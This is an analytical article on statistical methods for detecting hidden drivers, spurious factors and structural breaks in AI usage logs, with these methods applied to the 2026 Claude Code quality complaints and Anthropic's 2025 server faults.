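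The choice of datasets may favour the recurrence method, however. Three of the four drivers repeat in a fairly regular cycle, so it finds plenty of matches, and every method did worse on irregular drivers. None of the four drivers resembles a setting that someone changed once.

A separate experiment used simulated drivers that cycled through two, four or eight values. When the noise was higher, SHREC merged similar states, so a driver with eight values looked like one with fewer. As the noise fell, these merged groups split and SHREC's accuracy improved in steps. An AI provider's four effort levels might likewise appear as two in noisy logs.

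### Weak and strong driving

When a driver's influence is strong enough, a response becomes a function of the driver's state alone. Physicists call this generalised synchronisation. It makes the driver easy to recover, because every series then follows the driver in its own way. In Gilpin's simulations, SHREC became more accurate as the driver's influence grew. He favoured synchronised systems for his benchmarks, partly because they also suit simpler methods such as principal components.

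Synchronisation does cause problems for tests of who influences whom. Sauer and Sugihara (2024), in *Robust methods to detect coupling among nonlinear dynamic time series*, first test whether two series are related at all. They then take each moment in one series, list the other moments when that series was in a similar state, and check whether the second series moves steadily further away as the similarity in the first declines. If it does, the first series contains the full state of the second. The possible results are:

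- If this happens in one direction only, one series drives the other.
- If it happens in both, the series influence each other or are synchronised.
- If it happens in neither, a hidden driver affects both.

The method gave the right answers for simulated chaotic series with 1,000 points. But when Sauer and Sugihara tripled the strength of a one-way influence between two Lorenz systems, the systems synchronised and the method could no longer distinguish one-way from mutual influence. A strong hidden driver can have the same effect.

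For AI logs, noise is a bigger concern. The test indicates a hidden driver when it detects no slope in either direction, but noise also flattens slopes. Two noisy series that directly influence each other could therefore look like two effects of a hidden setting. Sauer and Sugihara acknowledge that their tests gradually fail on systems with random dynamics, and recommend other methods for those systems.

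### The effect of chaos

A system is chaotic if tiny differences in its state grow exponentially. To see how chaos affects SHREC, Gilpin paired systems from a collection of 135, using one as the driver and several copies of the other as the responses, and kept about 5,000 pairs with chaotic behaviour. He reports that recovery is harder when the driver is more chaotic and easier when the responses are. His explanation is that a chaotic driver produces more information to recover, while chaotic responses visit more varied states and so reveal information about the driver faster.

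The caption of the corresponding figure has the opposite signs, with a correlation with accuracy of +0.16 for chaos in the driver and −0.20 for chaos in the responses. The text is more likely to be right, because it agrees with Gilpin's explanation and with his finding that drivers with shorter cycles are generally easier to recover. Either way, the relationship is weak, since a rank correlation of 0.2 accounts for 4% of the variance in the ranks.

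### Slow drivers and neural networks

Slow feature analysis, which Wiskott and Sejnowski introduced, looks for the function of the observed series that changes as little as possible from one time to the next. The function must have mean 0 and variance 1, which rules out a constant. The candidates are combinations of functions that the analyst supplies, such as the series and their squares.

Suppose that z in the zero-covariance example has a 5% chance of switching each day. When y₁² and y₁ are both scaled to a variance of 1, the average squared daily change is 0.2 for y₁² and 2 for y₁, whose sign is random every day. Slow feature analysis would therefore choose the squares and recover the driver.

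Benkő and Somogyvári point out that the method works only if the driver changes slowly. Default settings often last weeks, so this doesn't restrict their use much, but a user's workload also grows slowly, and the method could recover that growth instead. The method also overfits easily. Fifty series have 1,275 squares and pairwise products, and with only 200 days of data, some combination of them would fit almost any slow curve. An analyst should limit the choice to a few functions and check the result on later data.

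For fast drivers, Benkő and Somogyvári propose a neural network called Mapper-Coach. The mapper reduces two successive values of y to a single number, and the coach uses that number and the previous value of x to predict the next value of x. If y does not influence x, y can improve the prediction only by providing information about the driver that x and y share, so training pushes the mapper to output the driver.

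They tested it on 20,000 time points from series simulated with equations like the one for y above. The mapper's output had a squared correlation of 0.97 with the hidden driver. Half of the 50 training runs failed, but those networks also predicted x badly, so an analyst could discard them without knowing the real driver.

The simulation had no noise, and Benkő and Somogyvári leave open how well the network would work on noisy data. They also warn that the connection between the two parts must be as narrow as possible, or it could carry information about y that has nothing to do with the driver. If y influences x directly, the mapper will output that influence, and the analyst could mistake it for a hidden driver. SHREC has the advantage of combining many series, while Mapper-Coach uses two.

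### Recurrence in AI logs

The published tests of these methods use physical, biological and simulated data, so we have to judge their value for AI logs from their assumptions. The first assumption is that the driver returns to earlier states, which doesn't hold when someone permanently edits a system prompt. Days before the edit may match each other, and so may days after it, but no day before the edit will match a day after it. A slow drift in the user's projects would separate earlier days from later ones in the same way.

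Anthropic lowered the default effort setting in Claude Code on 4 March 2026 and restored it on 7 April. If this setting drove the logs, days after 7 April should resemble days before 4 March more than they resemble the days in between. An analyst would have to exclude 8 to 10 April, when the bug in idle sessions was still active, and 16 to 20 April, when the prompt contained the extra line. That leaves 11 to 15 April and the days from 21 April onward. If those days matched February, a steady trend would be hard to accept as the explanation.

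Server load fits the assumption better, because it rises and falls every day. Three months of hourly data would contain about 90 samples from each hour of the day. The evidence for such a daily rhythm in GPT-4o was weak. Averaging by hour is simpler for a regular cycle, so recurrence methods would be more useful for load that rises at irregular times, such as after product launches. Probes would be better data than session logs, which also reflect users' periodic habits.

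The methods also assume that the responses cannot affect the driver, which is often false when the driver is a user's instructions. If the assistant starts skipping files, so the user adds "read before editing" to the project notes, the assistant's responses have changed one of its inputs.

A third assumption is that each series carries traces of the driver's past, which make delay vectors useful. A long coding session does, because earlier output stays in the context, and so does a project in which old bugs remain. Separate probes usually share no context, so earlier answers add information to the current one only to the extent that the driver persists. SHREC can still compare current values, but it then treats two different settings that produce the same answers as a return to the same state.

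Even if all three assumptions hold, noise can make the matches nearly useless. If a driver switches between −1 and 1, and a log series has a loading of 0.2 and a noise variance of 1, two days with opposite settings produce nearly equal values 96% as often as two days with the same setting. Sauer's algorithm would merge all the days. SHREC could accumulate the small difference over many series, but principal components can already do this if the responses are proportional.

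Values at a limit also create false matches. Gilpin warns about this for sensors that reach their maximum reading, and it can also happen with series taken from logs. For example, a weekly count of rare errors that is usually zero will seem to return to the same state almost every week, whatever the driver is doing.

### Whether the answer is unique

With linear responses and two drivers, any rotation of the factors fits the panel equally well. Allowing curved responses makes the ambiguity much worse. Aapo Hyvärinen and Petteri Pajunen proved in 1999 that if the observed series can be any smooth, invertible function of the drivers, infinitely many sets of independent drivers explain the same data.

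Two drivers f and g with independent standard normal distributions show why. Each day can be plotted as a point with coordinates f and g, then rotated around the origin by an angle that depends on its distance from the origin, which might be 10 degrees near the centre and 80 degrees further out. The joint distribution is the same in every direction and the rotation preserves areas, so the new coordinates are also independent and standard normal. They could have produced the same panel through different response curves. Each new coordinate is a nonlinear mixture of f and g, and collecting more days would not help to choose between the two pairs.

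This argument does not use the order of the days. Suppose f is a setting that drifts slowly, and g is a disturbance that takes a new value every day. After the rotation, both coordinates jump whenever g does, because g changes each point's distance from the origin and therefore how far it is rotated. An analyst who requires one driver to be slow, or each driver to depend only on its own past, can therefore reject the rotated pair.

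Hyvärinen and Hiroshi Morioka proved a theorem based on this idea in 2017. If the drivers are independent of one another and each depends on its own past in a way that a Gaussian process does not, the data determine each driver's path, except that the drivers may be relabelled and each one's values may be separately stretched or reversed. Stretching doesn't matter for a setting that is either high or low, because the dates of the changes stay the same. The theorem assumes at least as many series as drivers, no measurement noise, and response curves that stay fixed throughout the sample.

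An earlier result by the same two researchers, from 2016, uses changes in the drivers' distributions instead. If the drivers vary by different amounts in different periods of the sample, those differences can also remove most of the ambiguity. Nonstationarity in the drivers can therefore help an analyst, as long as the way the system responds to them stays the same.

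## When the system or its use is changing

Most time series from an AI system's logs drift because projects grow and people edit their prompts and change their habits. A series that has moved up or down tends to stay there. In a factor model, series that drift for unrelated reasons can produce a factor when no common driver exists, and a change in how the system responds can make one driver look like two.

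### Factors without a driver

In a random walk, each day's value is the previous day's value plus a new random step. *Spurious Factor Analysis* (Onatski and Wang, 2021) shows that in large panels of such series with no common driver, a few principal components still account for nearly all the variation. For independent random walks, the kth component's share of the variance approaches 6/(kπ)², so the first three components account for 61%, 15% and 7%, or 83% in total.

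The formula follows from writing each random walk, minus its mean, as a sum of cosine waves. The slowest wave completes half a cycle over the sample, the next a full cycle, the next one and a half, and so on. The weights on these waves are random and differ between series, and the weight on wave k has a variance proportional to 1/(kπ)². These terms sum to 1/6 over all k, so wave k's share of the variance is 6/(kπ)². All the series share the same waves, so principal component analysis returns the waves as factors and the weights as loadings.

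The shapes of these waves could easily mislead an investigator. The first runs smoothly from one extreme to the other, like the quality of a service in slow decline. The second falls and recovers, roughly as Claude Code's default effort setting did in spring 2026.

These percentages assume the analyst has not standardised the series. If the analyst first divides each series by its standard deviation, the formula in Onatski and Wang's *Supplement to "Spurious Factor Analysis"* gives about 44% for the first component and 71% for the first three.

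The usual safeguards don't help. Onatski and Wang found that standard criteria for the number of factors also select a few. Tests often reject the hypothesis that the residuals are random walks, so the factors appear to account for the drift. Comparing two halves of the panel doesn't help either, because large halves contain the same waves. The two estimates would agree closely even if the halves came from the logs of two unrelated users.

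### How little drift it takes

The supplement also covers series that are mostly ordinary noise with a weak random walk added. In a panel of 50 series and 200 days, a false factor appears once the random walk's daily steps exceed about 2% of the noise's standard deviation. Steps of that size typically move a series by 0.3 standard deviations over the whole period, too little to notice in a plot. The slowest wave then explains about 1% of each series' variance, which is also the detection limit for a real driver under independent noise, so a panel large enough to reveal a weak driver can also produce a false factor from equally weak drift.

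Series that return to an average can cause the same problem if they return slowly. *Spurious Factors in Data with Local-to-Unit Roots* (Onatski and Wang, 2024) gives an example in which the first component accounts for 38% of the variance even though there is no driver. In a 200-day sample, this example corresponds to correlations of 0.95 to 1 between successive days.

Weaker persistence also invalidates the noise edge used earlier. If 50 unrelated series each have a correlation of 0.9 between successive days, the edge for a 200-day panel rises from 2.25 to about 8. An eigenvalue of 6.3, which indicated a driver behind 9% of each series' variance when the days were independent, would then fall below the edge and no longer be evidence of a driver.

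Onatski and Wang also show that series that occasionally switch between two values produce similar waves, even if they switch independently. If 50 customers each turn a tool on or off once or twice, on unrelated dates, their logs could yield a smooth common factor even though no single event affected them all.

The blog post *Beware of Spurious Factors* relays a suggestion to plot the estimated factor next to a known spurious one. If they look alike, there is good reason to suspect the estimated factor is spurious too. But spurious factors can take almost any shape, depending on how the series behave, so a factor that doesn't look like a cosine may still be spurious.

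In a large panel of random walks, the waves are still the leading factors when a real driver is present but stationary, like server load that rises and falls every day. A driver can outrank them if it also drifts and strongly affects the whole panel.

### Forecast errors instead of levels

In *Principal Component Analysis for a Mix of Stationary and Nonstationary Variables*, Hamilton, Ma and Xi (2022) tested a remedy on simulated panels of 100 unrelated series, half random walks and half pure noise. With 100 time points, the first three components seemed to explain 38% of the variance. Bai and Ng's criterion selected at least two factors every time, and did worse as the sample grew.

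The remedy is to forecast each series from its own past and apply principal components to the forecast errors. For a horizon of h periods, the analyst regresses each series on its values from h periods ago and earlier. Every series gets the same treatment, so the analyst doesn't have to decide which ones are nonstationary. This helps because a random walk looks almost identical to a series that keeps 99% of its previous value each period, yet the usual practice is to difference only the random walk.

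The table shows how often the criterion correctly selected no factors:

| Data used | 100 time points | 200 time points | 600 time points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Levels | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Errors 24 periods ahead | 1% | 0% | 79% |
| Errors 12 periods ahead | 13% | 78% | 100% |
| Errors 8 periods ahead | 96% | 100% | 100% |
| Errors 1 period ahead | 100% | 100% | 100% |

Long forecast horizons work poorly in short samples because the errors of successive forecasts share many of the same shocks. The errors therefore drift too, and the false factors reappear.

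A very short horizon gives an auditor few days on which to see a lasting change to a hidden setting, because the forecasts are wrong only until they start to use data from after the change. The change is fully visible for one day with a one-day horizon and for eight days with an eight-day horizon. A longer horizon also reduces the influence of isolated extreme days, such as the day of an outage. About a week seems a reasonable compromise for a few months of daily logs, although a panel in which every series drifts could need a shorter horizon.

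Hamilton and colleagues also simulated panels with one real, stationary driver among drifting series. The first factor estimated from forecast errors 24 periods ahead had an average correlation of 0.98 with the driver in panels with at least 600 time points. The criterion still selected too many factors at 600 points, but it selected the right number in 86% of samples with 1,000 points.

### When the loadings change

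A model update can change how strongly each behaviour responds to a hidden setting. The economists Jörg Breitung and Sandra Eickmeier pointed out in 2011 that changes like this inflate the estimated number of factors.

Suppose a driver alternates between 1 and −1. Reads per edit have a loading of 0.8 and reasoning length a loading of 0.2, until an update after day 2 swaps the two loadings. Without noise, the series are:

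| Day | Driver | Reads per edit | Reasoning length | Sum | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.8 | 0.2 | 1.0 | 0.6 |
| 2 | −1 | −0.8 | −0.2 | −1.0 | −0.6 |
| 3 | 1 | 0.2 | 0.8 | 1.0 | −0.6 |
| 4 | −1 | −0.2 | −0.8 | −1.0 | 0.6 |

The principal components are proportional to the sum and the difference. Both reflect the same driver, but its sign is reversed in the difference after the update. Because the components are uncorrelated over the four days and account for 74% and 26% of the variance, an analyst would mistakenly report two drivers.

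The false second factor is easier to mistake for a real one when the panel has more series. With 25 series of each type and a noise variance of 1, it would have a strength of 4.5, nine times the detection limit for 200 days of data.

An analyst can catch this by correlating the two factors separately before and after each known update. Here the correlation is 1 before and −1 after. The analyst can also regress each series on the first factor in each period and compare the loadings. Including the second factor in that regression would hide the break, because reads per edit equal half the sum plus half the difference on all four days.

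If an update changes every loading by the same proportion, no second factor appears. The panel then looks the same whether a setting's effects have halved or someone has turned the setting halfway back. An analyst who can control the setting could measure its effects again after the update.

### Which changes the analyst is looking for

Some changes in an AI deployment are the hidden input itself, and others only get in the way. Often the same kind of change can be either, depending on who made it and whether the logs record it:

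| Change | Usual path | Possible hidden input | Nuisance |
|---|---|---|---|
| New model version | Step | The provider replaces the model but keeps its name | The logs record the new version |
| Changed tools | Step | The provider alters what a tool returns | The user installs or removes a tool |
| Users who adapt | Gradual | Other people edit instructions that the analyst cannot see | The user learns to write clearer requests |
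| More agents | Growth | The product starts helper agents out of sight | The user runs more sessions |
| Accumulating memory | Growth, with occasional resets | The product inserts stored notes that the user cannot read | The notes are files on the user's machine |

The analyst can split the sample at a recorded model update and look for factors in each part, or regress every series on a recorded quantity, such as the number of sessions, and look for factors in the residuals. Growth in the number of agents, which was large in benvanik's logs, needs a further correction because more agents produce more turns, and averages over more turns are less noisy.

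Users' adaptation is the hardest change to handle because users may be reacting to the hidden input. If they are, removing everything that correlates with, say, the length of their instructions also removes part of the evidence for that input. It is safer to adjust only for changes that the hidden input could not have caused.

### Remedies and their costs

All the standard remedies for drift can also remove or blur the driver. They come mostly from economics, and nobody appears to have compared them on AI logs.

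Onatski and Wang recommend differencing, but the earlier single-step example showed that this can make a lasting change about ten times harder to detect. Differencing can also remove a gradual driver altogether. If a service gets worse by the same amount every day, the daily differences are all equal, and subtracting their mean leaves zero.

In *Non-stationary Financial Risk Factors and Macroeconomic Vulnerability for the UK*, Varga and Szendrei (2024) raise a similar objection for financial stress, which tends to persist. They argue that a stationary model detects sudden surges but may miss a gradual build-up, and they build an index that allows for drift.

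The PANIC method, also by Bai and Ng, extracts factors from differences and then sums the changes to recover the factors in levels. In simulations by Hamilton and colleagues, it performed much like one-period forecast errors. An analyst should also compare the results from levels and differences, as Onatski and Wang advise. A factor that appears only in levels could be spurious or could be a real driver that moves slowly, so a mismatch needs more investigation.

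Detrending subtracts a straight line from each series. It works if the drift is a straight line, but a line also accounts for 75% of the variance of a single step halfway through the sample. Detrending also fails to fix the problem with random walks, where the largest false component still accounts for 38% of the remaining variance.

Rolling windows limit the damage from a break in the loadings, because most windows do not contain it. They also help when the drift is weak compared with the noise. However, pure random walks produce the same false factors in a short window as in a long one, because the formula 6/(kπ)² does not depend on sample length. Shortening the window from 200 days to 50 also doubles the detection limit for a 50-series panel, from 1% to 2% of each series' variance. A factor's sign is arbitrary, so the analyst has to align the signs before joining the windows.

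Another option is to let the loadings change gradually, for example by giving each one its own random walk in a state-space model. The model then multiplies two unknown paths, the loading and the driver, so a fall in either can account for a general weakening of responses unless the analyst restricts how the loadings move. If the loadings are flexible enough, they could absorb the variation caused by a real driver, and the analysis would miss it.

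A regime model switches between a few fixed sets of loadings. *Least squares estimation of large dimensional threshold factor models* (Massacci, 2017) studies models that switch when an observed variable crosses a threshold. In AI logs, that variable could be response time, if the assistant behaves differently on a busy server. Each regime needs enough days of data to estimate its loadings, so a regime model would not suit a four-day prompt change.

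### Regimes in the weights of trained models

When no observed variable shows which regime a system is in, a hidden Markov model can infer the regimes from the data. Guan (2026), in *Latent States in Neural Networks*, applied this method to the weights of small classifiers trained on changing data. The two datasets were Reddit posts labelled by type of misinformation, in 35 windows of 60 days, and Yelp reviews labelled by star rating, in 56 windows of 90 days.

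Guan's procedure was:

1. Train ten classifiers on each window, each from a different random start.
2. Match up their hidden units, because two networks can do the same calculation with the units in a different order.
3. Reduce the weights to a few principal components and average them over the ten classifiers.
4. Fit a hidden Markov model to the averages in date order. It can stay in its current state or move on to the next, but never go back.

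Guan then tested each classifier on data from the other windows. Classifiers did better on windows in the same state as their training data, even after Guan controlled for the time between windows. The result held for both datasets but was weaker for Yelp, where the mix of ratings was more stable.

Time order alone would produce some of this advantage, because any method that cuts a drifting series into consecutive blocks tends to group similar periods together. The most informative comparison is therefore with blocks of equal length, which the inferred states beat only modestly. The states also followed shifts in the mix of labels more closely than they followed distances between the weights, although some advantage remained after Guan adjusted for the labels.

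An outside auditor cannot see a provider's weights, but could train a small classifier on each week of logs and apply the same method to those classifiers. Nobody appears to have tried this. The rule against returning to an earlier state would have to change, because otherwise the auditor could not use the model to detect that Anthropic had restored an earlier effort setting.

### Panels simulated without a driver

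The most useful precaution is to run the same analysis on data with no common driver and compare the results. As Onatski and Wang recount, the economist Harald Uhlig did this in 2009 for a study of 245 quarterly economic series. He simulated unrelated series with similar persistence and extracted factors from them. These factors explained nearly the same share of the variance as those from the real data, so he at first suspected an error in his code.

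For a panel of log series, the procedure would be:

1. Regress each series on its own previous values to estimate its persistence and the size of its random shocks.
2. Simulate an independent series from each regression, with the same number of time points and the same gaps as the real one.
3. Process the simulated panel in exactly the same way as the real panel, including any standardising, differencing or detrending, and record the largest eigenvalue.
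4. Repeat this 1,000 times. The p-value is the share of simulated panels whose largest eigenvalue is at least as large as the real one.

Spurious factors from random walks are smooth, so a sharp step on the date of a suspected change is better evidence of a real common driver than a large eigenvalue. The analyst can test the step with the same simulations, by counting how many simulated factors jump at least as much on that date.

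The simulated series are independent, so they don't reproduce noise that real series share, for instance through a common denominator, and the analyst has to account for that noise separately. A real driver can also make the test too strict. If it causes a lasting step in every series, the step raises the estimate of persistence, and the simulated series drift more than they should. Estimating persistence from a period before the suspected change avoids this.

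In short samples the error goes the other way, because regressions underestimate persistence. If the true correlation between successive values is 0.9, the average estimate is about 0.88 with 200 time points but only around 0.5 with ten, the number of weekly values in benvanik's logs. The simulated panels would drift much less than the real one, so a false factor could easily pass the test.

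## Finding out what the driver was

Statistical methods can estimate when a hidden driver changed, but identifying the driver takes other evidence, such as a list of dated changes or an experiment. The complaints about Claude Code in spring 2026 are a good test case because a developer team published figures from its logs and Anthropic later published the causes it had found.

### Who wrote the complaint

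News reports attribute the analysis to the wrong person, or at least to only one of the people involved. An account called StellarAccident posted the complaint as an issue (a public problem report) on Claude Code's GitHub page. PC Gamer's *AMD's senior director of AI thinks 'Claude has regressed'* links this account to Laurenzo, who runs AI work at the chip company AMD. InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints to Three* (2026) also credits her with the log analysis.

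However, the same analysis is on benvanik's account as a gist, a page for sharing text or code. Its closing note credits someone called Ben with building the analysis tools. In the Hacker News thread *Issue*, a user called noxa claimed to have written the report and linked to another file on benvanik's account. Most likely, Laurenzo filed the issue for a team, Ben supplied the logs and directed the analysis, and Claude Opus 4.6 wrote the text.

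### What the logs showed

Reads per edit fell in almost every week. The table sets the weekly figures beside the changes that either side has dated:

| Week starting | Reads per edit | Dated changes |
|---|---|---|
| 26 January | 21.8 | Logs begin on 30 January |
| 2 February | 6.3 | |
| 9 February | 5.2 | Opus 4.6 arrives with "adaptive thinking" (9 February) |
| 16 February | 2.8 | |
| 23 February | 3.2 | |
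| 2 March | 2.5 | Medium effort becomes the default (3 or 4 March); Anthropic starts to hide reasoning text (5 March) |
| 9 March | 2.2 | All reasoning text hidden (12 March); longer context window (13 March) |
| 16 March | 1.7 | |
| 23 March | 2.0 | Bug in idle sessions begins (26 March) |
| 30 March | 1.6 | Logs end on 1 April |

The 21.8 figure is weak evidence because it covers only three days and, based on the published percentages, probably no more than about 100 edits. In mid-March, the team's agents made more than 900 edits a day.

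Other indicators got worse too:

| | 30 Jan – 12 Feb | 13 Feb – 7 Mar | 8 – 23 Mar | 24 Mar – 1 Apr |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Edits to files the model had not recently read | 6.2% | 24.2% | 33.7% | – |
| Visible self-corrections per 1,000 tool calls | 8.2 | 15.9 | 21.0 | 26.6 |
| User interruptions per 1,000 tool calls | 0.9 | 1.9 | 5.9 | 11.4 |
| Whole-file rewrites, as a share of changes to files | 4.9% | – | 10.0% | 11.1% |

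The share of the user's prompts that showed frustration rose from 5.8% before 8 March to 9.8% afterwards. The word "simplest", which benvanik treats as a sign of corner-cutting, became more than twice as common in the model's output.

benvanik's explanation is that the model was reasoning less, so it edited without doing the research first. The report ties this to the hiding of the reasoning text, which Anthropic introduced in stages. The logs had 1.5% of reasoning blocks hidden on 5 March, 25% on 7 March, 58% on 8 March and all of them from 12 March. On this account the reasoning had already become shorter in February, and hiding the text kept users from noticing.

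### Anthropic's two replies

bcherny answered in early April that the hiding affected only the display. It did not change how much the model reasoned, and users could turn summaries of the reasoning back on. He named two other changes that could have shortened the reasoning. Adaptive thinking, in which the model decides for itself how long to reason instead of working to a fixed budget, became the default with Opus 4.6 on 9 February. Medium effort became the default on 3 March (Anthropic later gave the date as 4 March).

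In its postmortem of 23 April, Anthropic blamed three changes: the medium effort default, the bug in idle sessions and the added line in the system prompt. All three affected Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6, and the prompt line also affected Opus 4.7. That line had passed several weeks of internal testing. Anthropic found the damage only when it removed lines from the system prompt and ran a broader set of evaluations. One of these evaluations showed the 3% drop for both Opus models.

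### Which explanations the dates weaken

The prompt line can't explain anything in these logs, because it was added two weeks after they end. The bug in idle sessions began on 26 March, after reads per edit had fallen as low as 1.7. The bug could have contributed to the late rise in interruptions, since it made the model forgetful and repetitive.

The medium effort default came too late to explain most of the fall. Reads per edit dropped from 6.3 in the week of 2 February to 1.6 at the end, and two thirds of that drop had happened by the week of 23 February. The March changes could explain only the fall from about 3.0 in late February to about 2.0 in mid-March. Even that may not be due to the new default, because noxa says he got the poor results with effort set to maximum and adaptive thinking switched off, in which case neither default would have applied. He does not say when he chose those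 settings, so we can't tell for which weeks this rules out the defaults.

So the largest fall came before all three changes described in the postmortem. InfoQ concluded that the reported symptoms closely match the causes Anthropic identified, which is fair for the kinds of symptom but not for their timing.

Hiding the text has the same timing problem as an explanation, and benvanik's own estimates are further evidence against it. Median reasoning length was about 560 characters on 1–5 March and about 600 once all the text was hidden. Because the change was introduced in stages, the same user had both hidden and visible reasoning on 7 March, the busiest day in the logs with 11,721 requests, and again on 8 March. If Anthropic chose at random which sessions to include, comparing reads per edit between the hidden and visible sessions would be a better test of whether hiding made any difference.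 The report doesn't include this comparison.

The changes of 9 February fit the reasoning lengths best, because the estimated median length fell by two thirds between early and late February. They fit the number of reads per edit less well, because it was still 5.2 in the week of 9 February and fell sharply only in the following week. A gradual switch to the new model or a change in the work could produce this delay.

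Rationing by server load, which benvanik also suspected, has weak support in the logs. Axios' *Anthropic's AI downgrade stings power users* (2026) reports that Anthropic denied that the effort change was linked to limits on computing capacity. benvanik argued for rationing on the grounds that reasoning length had come to vary much more by hour. Before the reasoning was hidden, the highest hourly median signature size was 2.6 times the lowest, and afterwards it was 8.8 times the lowest. But the highest hour, 1 a.m., had only 13 blocks of reasoning, and the next highest had 50. Without those two hours, the later ratio is also 2.6. Reasoning was also 18% shorter outside working hours than during them, the opposite of the pattern benvanik had set out to test.

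Anthropic's release notes point to another possible driver, which neither side discussed. On 13 March, Opus 4.6 began using a million-token context window by default on several plans, including the Max plan that benvanik used. Reads per edit reached 1.7 the week after. Some users in the Hacker News thread blamed the new default, and one wrote that switching it off roughly restored the earlier quality.

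### Changes on the user's side

The team's growth in concurrent sessions and projects came too late to explain the February fall, but it overlaps with every change in March.

The 80-fold rise in requests to the model may also be overstated, because the February count is probably incomplete. The published percentages imply about 16,000 tool calls between 30 January and 12 February, but the report lists only 1,498 requests in all of February. That would be more than ten tool calls per request, compared with fewer than two in March.

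Running more agents can change the indicators even if the model stays the same. About a quarter of the March requests came from subagents, which are helper agents that a main agent starts for jobs such as research. If a subagent reads a file and the main agent edits it, a script that checks only the main agent's history will count an edit without a read. Later in March the user went back to closely supervising single sessions, and a person watching one agent will notice more mistakes and press Escape more often than a person running ten.

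The type of work could matter even more. Reads fell from 46.5% of tool calls in the early period to 31.0% in mid-March, while edits rose from 7.1% to 15.4%. Most of the fall in the ratio of reads to edits came from more editing, since the ratio would have fallen to 4.4 rather than 2.0 if edits had stayed at 7.1%. A careless model would produce this change, but so would a project that had moved from design to repair. The team had merged 191,000 lines of code in one weekend during the good period, and a Hacker News commenter suggested that the code might be too tangled for Claude to maintain.

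The most striking indicator is also the least reliable. benvanik wrote a script that searched the model's messages for phrases such as "known limitation" or "good stopping point". It found 173 after 8 March and none before. But he added each phrase in response to a specific incident, and describes the script as unnecessary during the good period. It probably wasn't running then. (The totals don't agree either. The daily counts add up to 176 and the counts by category to 149.)

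Running the script on the February transcripts would help but would not remove the bias, because a list of phrases that annoyed someone in March will match March's wording better than February's, especially with a new model in between. A fairer test would have someone label messages from both periods without seeing the dates. From 8 March, the script was also another new input to the sessions it measured, because each match stopped the model from finishing and inserted an instruction to continue.

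### The faults of August and September 2025

Anthropic had already had a similar problem the year before, with three faults in its servers instead of its coding product. *a postmortem of three recent issues*, a summary of the company's report, and InfoQ's account give these details:

- **Routing.** From 5 August, about 0.8% of requests to Sonnet 4 went to servers meant for a version with a longer context window. A change in load balancing on 29 August sent more requests the wrong way, and the share reached 16% in the worst hour, on 31 August.
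- **Corrupted output.** A wrong setting on servers that use Google's TPU chips caused errors as the model wrote. It affected Opus 4 and 4.1 from 25 to 28 August and Sonnet 4 from 25 August to 2 September.
- **Compiler.** A latent fault in the compiler for the same type of chip affected Haiku 3.5 for almost two weeks.

Anthropic did not find all three bugs at once, even with access to its own servers. Its incident page, *Model output quality* (2025), announced two resolved bugs on 9 September while the company was still investigating complaints about Opus 4.1.

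The share of requests affected also varied greatly with the route a customer used. A comment on Hacker News quotes Anthropic's figure that the routing fault affected less than 0.0004% of requests on Google's Vertex AI platform between 27 August and 16 September. That rate is at least 40,000 times lower than Sonnet 4's in its worst hour. The commenter used Claude Code through Vertex and had never noticed a problem.

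### Loadings by slice of traffic

Both episodes are easier to understand as a factor model in which each series is a slice of traffic, such as one model on one platform. A fault's loading on a slice is the share of the slice's requests it reaches, multiplied by how much it harms each one. The following tables are reconstructed from the published dates and descriptions. Anthropic did not describe its investigation this way or report fitting a factor model. A plus sign means the fault affected the slice, and a zero means the accounts report no effect.

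| 2025 fault | Sonnet 4, Anthropic's API | Sonnet 4, Vertex AI | Opus 4 and 4.1, Anthropic's API | Haiku 3.5, Anthropic's API |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Routing | + | Almost 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Corrupted output | + | 0 | + | 0 |
| Compiler | + | Not stated | 0 | + |

(The plus sign for the compiler fault on Sonnet 4 comes from the incident page, which lists some Sonnet 4 requests alongside Haiku 3.5.)

| 2026 change | Claude Code, default effort | Claude Code, user-chosen effort | Claude Code, default effort, resumed after an idle hour | Direct API requests |
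|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medium effort, 4 March – 7 April | + | 0 | + | 0 |
| Idle-session bug, 26 March – 10 April | 0 | 0 | + | 0 |
| Prompt line, 16 – 20 April | + | + | + | 0 |

The rows in each table are not multiples of one another, so the slices could separate the three causes even if they had all begun on the same day. A single average has only one loading for each cause, so it could not separate causes that began together.

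The following example, with invented numbers for 2026, shows how the average misleads. Suppose 60% of sessions use the default effort, 20% use an effort level the user chose, and the other 20% use the default and have resumed after an idle hour. Suppose also that medium effort lowers a quality score by 2 points, the bug lowers it by 10, and the prompt line lowers it by 3.

| Dates | Default effort | Chosen effort | Resumed after idle | Average |
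|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 – 25 March | −2 | 0 | −2 | −1.6 |
| 26 March – 6 April | −2 | 0 | −12 | −3.6 |
| 7 – 9 April | 0 | 0 | −10 | −2.0 |
| 10 – 15 April | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 16 – 19 April | −3 | −3 | −3 | −3.0 |

Subtracting the first slice from the third isolates the bug, and subtracting the second from the first isolates the effort setting. Someone who saw only the last column would probably look for a single intermittent fault.

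Averaging also makes small faults very hard to detect. Suppose a model normally answers 80% of test questions correctly, but only 60% when requests are misrouted. If 0.8% of requests are misrouted, the average falls by 0.16 points. Detecting that drop with 80% probability would take about 980,000 graded answers before the change and as many after it. At the peak of 16% misrouted, it would take about 2,600 in each period. An analyst who could identify the misrouted requests would need only about 79 of them and 79 normal ones. The provider can identify them if it records which server handled each request, but the user's logs don't include that information.

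Users can still divide their own data in some useful ways. Timestamps show which sessions sat idle for an hour, so benvanik could have compared turns before and after the gap, in sessions from before and after 26 March. The idle-session bug also made the service reprocess text it would normally have cached, which Anthropic believes is why some users reached their usage limits unusually fast. A jump in uncached text after an idle hour would point to this bug rather than to lower effort.

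A change can also reach different slices of users on different dates. Anthropic's postmortem gives 7 April as the end of the medium effort default, but the release notes for that day list only Team and Enterprise customers and users who paid through an API key or a cloud platform. If someone on a Max plan saw no recovery that day, effort could still have mattered. According to InfoQ, one user found that the system prompt still contained the instructions to be brief after Anthropic said it had removed them.

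### When two causes look the same

Comparing slices and dates can't separate two causes that begin together and affect every series in the same proportions. According to bcherny, a new model and adaptive thinking both arrived on 9 February. If their effects are proportional, any split of the fall between them fits the logs equally well.

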